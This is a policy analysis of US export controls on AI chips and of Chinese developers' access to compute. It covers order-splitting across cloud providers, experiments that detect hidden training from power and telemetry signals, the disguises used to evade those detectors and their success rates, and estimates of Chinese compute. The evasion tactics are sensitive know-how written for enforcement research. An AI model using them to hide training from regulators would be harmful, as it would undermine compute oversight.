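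*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this kind of splitting to "structuring", in which criminals break up a sum of money to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Researchers disagree about how easily providers could notice it. Seferis and Fist are optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that providers could look at how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses, but says this would likely be difficult unless providers share information. The customer can also blur the pattern by synchronizing less often.

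A shared register of customers would help more than traffic analysis by a single provider. If every provider had to report each Chinese customer with 75 or more H100s, a company that wanted 7,000 without appearing in the register would have to spread them across about 95 providers. The register would work only if it correctly identified who was behind each customer, because ten front companies for one actor would look like ten small customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud's many apparently separate customers may all be working for one actor.

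### Recognizing training from outside

Unlike running a finished model (inference), training involves calculating and applying changes to the model's weights. These extra steps affect power use, memory use and traffic between chips, so a monitor may be able to recognize training without seeing the model or the data.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a program to distinguish AI training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. Even at that error rate, most alarms could be false when training is rare. If a provider ran 1,000 jobs and ten of them were hidden training,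 it could expect about ten correct alarms and thirty false ones.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the detector to catch them. One disguise mixed each batch of training with up to twenty batches of inference. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the detector and stopped training whenever its estimate rose too high. Such tactics escaped the previous version up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of them, the detector caught 43 to 87 percent of runs that used a tactic it had not been trained on.

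Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, partly because of the traffic between the chips, and the detector caught at least 99.6 percent of this training. That is encouraging for enforcement because anyone near BIS's threshold is using hundreds of chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

The readings pass through software that the data center operator controls. An honest operator can use them to monitor a dishonest tenant, but a dishonest operator could send BIS invented readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an H200. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

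Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99 percent of training under three of four disguises, without prior examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and hide the updates among stretches of inference. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, but rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the short dip in power during each update.

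The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At 69 percent, a customer with 757 H100s would get as much training done as an undisguised customer with about 230. This slowdown may be a better deterrent than the detector, because a customer that rents more chips to make up for it goes over the threshold.

A detector trained on examples of cheating may miss a new kind. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work, so that it flagged anything unfamiliar. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings that contained forbidden training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

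The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 758 chips would produce about 86 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would need some way to combine them. The recordings of permitted work are another weak point, because the inspector has to make them on the operator's chips. Kimpson found that hiding 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm level stopped the monitor from detecting one of the disguises, with no sign that anything was wrong.

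A single power meter for the whole building would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, all the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a program tracking this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs. The only one of eight disguises that worked was varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. A day of observation still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs that used it, and a developer using it would have needed 93 to 267 percent more computing power to get an equally good model.

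These results come from simulated power data in which the main job accounted for 90 percent of the computers' peak power. A customer at BIS's threshold would use about half a percent of the power of an average Malaysian data center. A building-wide meter might show that a site is mostly a Chinese company's training cluster, but it would probably not detect one Chinese tenant among many.

None of the four experiments tested whether an inspector could recognize recommender systems, which is the distinction § 744.24 requires. That distinction may be harder to draw. ByteDance has to train its recommender systems as well as run them, so detecting training would not prove that it had broken a promise. An inspector could in principle use the permitted-work method to learn what ByteDance's video recommendations look like and flag everything else, but might need new recordings whenever the company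 changed its software. The experiments would be more directly useful if BIS granted licenses on condition that a customer only run finished models.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests a more modest procedure that suits these error rates better. The customer declares what it will run, the provider compares the declaration with an automated classification of the workload, and people investigate cases where the two disagree or the classification is uncertain.

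### What monitoring gives away

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy because power and temperature readings contain no text, training data or model weights. That is fair for readings taken once a second, but faster measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp, who sampled ten million times a second, note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks, and to reconstruct what users had typed.

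An inspector could collect less data, since the detector was almost as accurate when it used only one in 256 measurements, or about 39,000 a second. A sensible rule would cap the sampling rate and have the probe send a verdict instead of the recording, though the customer would then have to trust whoever built the probe.

Network monitoring raises the same concern more strongly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes producing evidence, which the operator cannot alter, about all data entering and leaving a cluster, so that an auditor can check that nothing undeclared ran there. Such evidence could be very useful against a dishonest operator. But most data centers also have tenants that are not Chinese companies. A Japanese hospital, for example, may reasonably object to an American-approved device on the line that carries its patients' records.

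Identity records are sensitive too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers log all access and use under verified names. Such a log could show a company when a competitor had started a large training run, so providers have good reason to store only what the rule requires.

### Chips that are already installed

These methods all work only if the operator cooperates or fears the consequences of refusing. BIS can fine a foreign company without a foreign court's approval, but will have trouble collecting if the company has no American assets. Criminal prosecution requires an arrest and usually extradition. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it would require direct access to the company's records and perhaps on-site inspections.

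BIS's main threat, a cutoff from future chips, would take a long time to hurt an operator that already has enough chips. Avellar and Grunewald report failure rates that imply about nine in every 2,000 advanced chips need replacing each year. An operator with 2,000 chips and no access to spares would still have more than 1,970 after three years. Its chips would lose value as faster ones appeared, but a Chinese customer that could not lawfully use those might keep paying for the older ones.

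A host government has more direct powers than the United States. Malaysian officials can enter a data center in Malaysia and demand its logs, so a monitoring law like the one Malaysia was considering in November 2026 could do more for enforcement than another American penalty.

### Reports, auditors and signed readings

BIS has more influence before it approves a shipment than afterwards, so most of the practical proposals attach duties to the approval. The validated end user program is a precedent. When BIS opened it to data centers in 2024, it said applicants might have to provide detailed information about their customers, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) reported. Approved data centers must also report twice a year and keep inventories of their chips, which BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't require.

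Someone would have to check the reports. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, nearly double the 2026 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They want BIS to accredit private auditors to review providers' customer checks and the amount of computing power sold to each customer. No such system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of computing power as moderately effective and fairly intrusive.

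They also point out that an audit of customer checks relies on the company to say which customers are large enough to report. They propose automatically comparing the reports with export licenses and shipping records. That would work better for chip sales than for rentals, because a new rental creates no shipping record. An auditor of a cloud provider could instead compare the provider's bills to customers with its electricity use and the number of chips on the site. If 3,000 chips are busy and the bills cover only 2,000, the provider would need to account for the other 1,000.

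Hardware could make the readings themselves more trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari list what this would take:

- The monitor must read the chip's counters through a path that the operator can't alter.
- The chip must sign the readings, as it would in a location check, so that nobody can replay an old recording.
- The machine must prove at startup that it is running the approved monitoring program.

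*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further and considers hardware-backed certificates showing which workload a chip has run. Either approach would take years to cover most of the market if it depended on new chips, and the installed chips that BIS can influence least would be covered last.

### Cost and lost business

Providers' complaint about cost is partly justified for the more elaborate methods. One method, which Rahman and Tajdari compare with their own, uses a detailed profiling tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. The chips' standard readings cost practically nothing to collect. Most of the expense would be in staff to check owners and follow up alarms. BIS could limit that expense by exempting small customers, but this would make it easier to avoid the checks by splitting a large order.

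American providers have less reason to fear losing customers to foreign rivals now that § 744.24 applies to those rivals too. But operators still differ in how carefully they check their customers. A customer with something to hide will choose the operator that asks the fewest questions, so careful companies could lose business to careless ones in any country. BIS could counter this by reviewing applications from audited operators faster. It is less able to counter competition from data centers that use Chinese chips, though China's limited production kept that alternative small in 2026.

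Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as the strongest skeptic, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over all computing infrastructure. This is a persuasive argument against trying to stop every training run, but the BIS rule does some good even if it only forces a Chinese developer to maintain twenty contracts through front companies and use a third of its computing power to disguise the workload. Those burdens will shrink if training over slow connections keeps improving, and a threshold that applies to each provider separately would then restrict very little.

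## What the controls did to Chinese developers' access to computing power

At the end of 2025, after three years of controls, Chinese companies could still use AI computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100 chips, or 14 percent of the world's total. This is the median estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), and it includes chips rented abroad. The world total, about 20 million, comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Both figures compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one.

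ChinaTalk added up four kinds of supply:

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company filings and Epoch AI's sales data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chip makers' reports and Epoch AI's data |
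| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on known projects, with an allowance for unknown ones |

The largest source is also the least certain. The estimated total ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second estimate for ChinaTalk, based on how many chips China would need to train and run its models, also came to about 2.8 million. The two estimates were made separately, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring.

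Chinese official figures are similar. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a capacity of 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 16-bit numbers in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that gives twice that figure for the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100s if it also refers to 16-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million.

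Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, which would bring ChinaTalk's total to about 3 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so its figures for China greatly understate what Chinese developers can use.

### How China's share changed

Legal imports are the easiest part to follow over time. By the end of 2023, on ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies had legally bought about 218,000 H100 equivalents, mostly A100s, A800s and H800s. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Working backward from the end of 2025 gives the world total two years earlier:

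20 million ÷ 3.3² = about 1.8 million H100 equivalents

Legal imports to China were about 12 percent of the world total at the end of 2023. Over the next two years they doubled, but the world total grew elevenfold, so their share fell to 2.3 percent. The drop in share somewhat overstates the loss, because H20s make up nearly half of the later import total and run models better than their 8-bit speed suggests.

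Other sources made up much of the difference. Smuggled and Chinese-designed chips brought the share of world capacity inside China to about 9 percent at the end of 2025, and rented capacity brought the share available to Chinese companies to 14 percent. On these rough numbers, the controls changed where Chinese computing power came from much more than they reduced China's share, although that share might have grown without the controls.

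Estimates for other dates are hard to compare. Tao cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI that put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and China's at 15 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the shares at 72 percent and about 10 percent, counting all chips since 2022, including those China made. The earlier figures came from a partial list of large clusters and the later ones from customs and production data, so the drop in China's share may be partly due to the change of method. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used Epoch AI's cluster data, warned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds.

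To keep a 14 percent share through 2026, Chinese companies would have needed more than 9 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. Neither Huawei nor Nvidia came close to supplying the additional computing power this required. Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached mainland China by November. China's share therefore fell unless smuggling or rentals grew enormously.

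### Who rented abroad, and how much

The biggest item in ChinaTalk's rental estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle. ByteDance also had an arrangement with a smaller provider, Aolani Cloud, and Tencent and Alibaba had projects across Southeast Asia.

Alibaba was also a customer of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, writes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which is unusual for a company that only wants to rent servers. Nvidia's auditors at first found only 86,000 of the chips, so some may not have been rented out. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them.

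Other known deals are much smaller. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan provide about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s, or 3 percent of ChinaTalk's rental estimate. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia are equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers how much of their computing power went to Chinese companies, and none would say.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel long distances. That seems wrong for a single large cluster, because the chips that have to exchange results very quickly are in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing only has to send instructions and receive reports. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

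Chinese companies said more about shortages than about renting computing power. In May 2025 Tencent told investors that it had enough advanced chips to train several more generations of models. In November it said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough chips. That same month, Alibaba said it could not install servers fast enough to meet customers' demand. These statements suggest that the largest companies were shorter of computing power for running models than for training them.

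Smaller developers were in a weaker position. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. They said Moonshot would expect to need at least a year between major releases, instead of its usual six months, if it could no longer use any chips abroad. If each release takes a fixed amount of computing, this means Moonshot gets at least half of its computing power from abroad. ChinaTalk's figures put the average for Chinese companies at 36 percent, and losing that much would stretch a six-month gap to just over nine months.

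The forecast is also a worst case. Under the November 2026 rule, Moonshot can still rent up to 757 H100s from a foreign data center without a license, or any number in the United States for ordinary commercial work. It may also be renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report on Chinese financing filings that says Moonshot rents them from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

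Early signs suggested that the rule was reducing Chinese demand. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though the drop could have other causes.

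### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match the best American score on an index of many tests. TIME reports Epoch AI's finding that they have been seven months behind on average. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and American companies' measures against distillation.

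DeepSeek has been unusually open about its need for chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it.

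Huawei was more optimistic. One of its executives said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had given Xi Jinping a similarly hopeful account that February. DeepSeek is a more reliable source on whether there are enough good chips, because it has to train models on them, while Huawei sells them.

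The difference in computing power is much larger than the gap between models would suggest. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. By the estimate of Ho and colleagues, the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power and no other advantage would have to wait for methods to become seven times as efficient:

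8 × log₂ 7 = about 22 months

The measured gap is a third of that, partly because national totals don't reliably show how much computing power one developer can use for one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and running its models. A Chinese company that concentrates its chips on training can get closer to the leaders than the national totals imply. More efficient methods or distillation could explain the rest of the difference.

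### Three explanations

Supporters say the controls slowed China down. David Feith of the Hudson Institute gives them much of the credit for the widening gap between American and Chinese chips. He says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would also be more than all the computing power ChinaTalk counted in 2025, including rentals.

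CFR also says that Huawei could increase its chip production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which puts Huawei's output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. A hundredfold increase from that level would be nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 output, so CFR either started from a much lower base or exaggerated.

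Chinese chips can still handle large computing jobs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* recounts a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

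But the Inner Mongolia site has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, and its computers draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 1.25 for an H100 server. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries. Chip quality and supply are harder problems. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese chips had many defects and were spread across many developers.

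Critics, including Nvidia, say the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* calls Huawei the primary beneficiary, and TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The controls also cost Nvidia money. According to Geopolitechs, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, when it sold no H20s in China. The drop equaled about 12 percent of Nvidia's $33.8 billion in revenue from data center processors that quarter, which was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

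A large share of the Chinese market is weak evidence that the controls strengthened Huawei. The US and Chinese governments were both keeping Nvidia's best chips out, so Huawei and its Chinese rivals could take most of the market without making many chips. Huawei is short of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity. Reliable sales help it pay for research and new factories, but more customers do not quickly fix either shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

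It is also unclear how much of China's effort to make its own chips was a response to the controls. AI Central points out that China started its third national semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, long before the US loosened the H200 rules. It started the first such fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, but the Chinese government would have wanted domestic chips anyway.

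The third explanation is that Chinese developers learned to build capable models with less computing power. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls gave the United States time but also pushed Chinese companies toward designs that need less hardware. DeepSeek-V3, which performed well after a comparatively small training run, supports this explanation. But Chinese developers also used American models' answers to train their own. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of this method.

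A shortage of chips can slow Chinese developers, make them more efficient and help Huawei at the same time, so the dispute is mostly about the size of each effect.

### Evidence that could separate them

In October 2026, Chinese companies paid about three times the previous year's price for an H200 server. High prices like this are the best evidence that the shortage is real, because companies with all the computing power they could use would not have paid them. But prices do not measure how much better Chinese models would have been with more chips.

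The timing of one delay can help separate the effects of limits on distillation from those of limits on computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said this was partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation were increasingly effective. The new limits on rentals took effect only on November 19, so they can hardly explain a delay that began earlier, though the same person said they could push the release into 2027. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, matches models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm that, and Z.AI did not rely heavily on answers from American models in training, it would be good evidence for efficiency.

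Full training records would better show how much of Chinese developers' results came from efficiency. If they matched American results with less computing power and without training on American models' outputs, efficiency would explain most of their success. Companies sometimes publish the size of a training run, but they have good reason not to disclose training on a competitor's outputs.

Critics say the restrictions on the H20 sent customers to Huawei. The best period for testing this is early 2024 to April 2025, when Chinese companies could legally buy H20s and bought about 1.5 million. If Huawei was selling every chip it could make then, the later restrictions gave it few extra sales in the short run. If it had unsold stock until H20 sales stopped, the critics are right. Finding out which is true would take quarterly figures for Huawei's production, orders and prices, which it does not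 publish.

Forecasts of stricter controls also depend heavily on Chinese production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. It considers two policies, one that channels Chinese rentals through American cloud companies and one that combines strict limits on rentals and smuggling with an end to H200 licenses:

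| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict controls would therefore matter far more in 2030 if Chinese factories produce less than expected. Rhodium Group treats Chinese production as independent of American policy, but critics argue that strict controls would speed it up. If the critics are right, the United States is less likely to get the 17-fold advantage.

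No country offers a clean comparison for measuring the effect of the controls. Companies in France and Japan could buy H100s freely for most of this period, and the best open models still came from China. This suggests that chips alone are not enough, but it does not show what Chinese developers would have done with more of them. Comparing China before and after the controls is little better, because BIS changed the rules almost every year, Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each change, and Beijing began blocking American chips itself.

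Comparisons between Chinese companies can't easily isolate the effect of computing power. ByteDance has more of it overseas than most of its rivals, but it also has more money and more engineers. The February 17, 2027 deadline for existing rentals could provide a useful test because it will affect some developers much more than others. But American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time, so a developer that falls behind in 2027 may have lost both its rented chips and its access to answers from American models.
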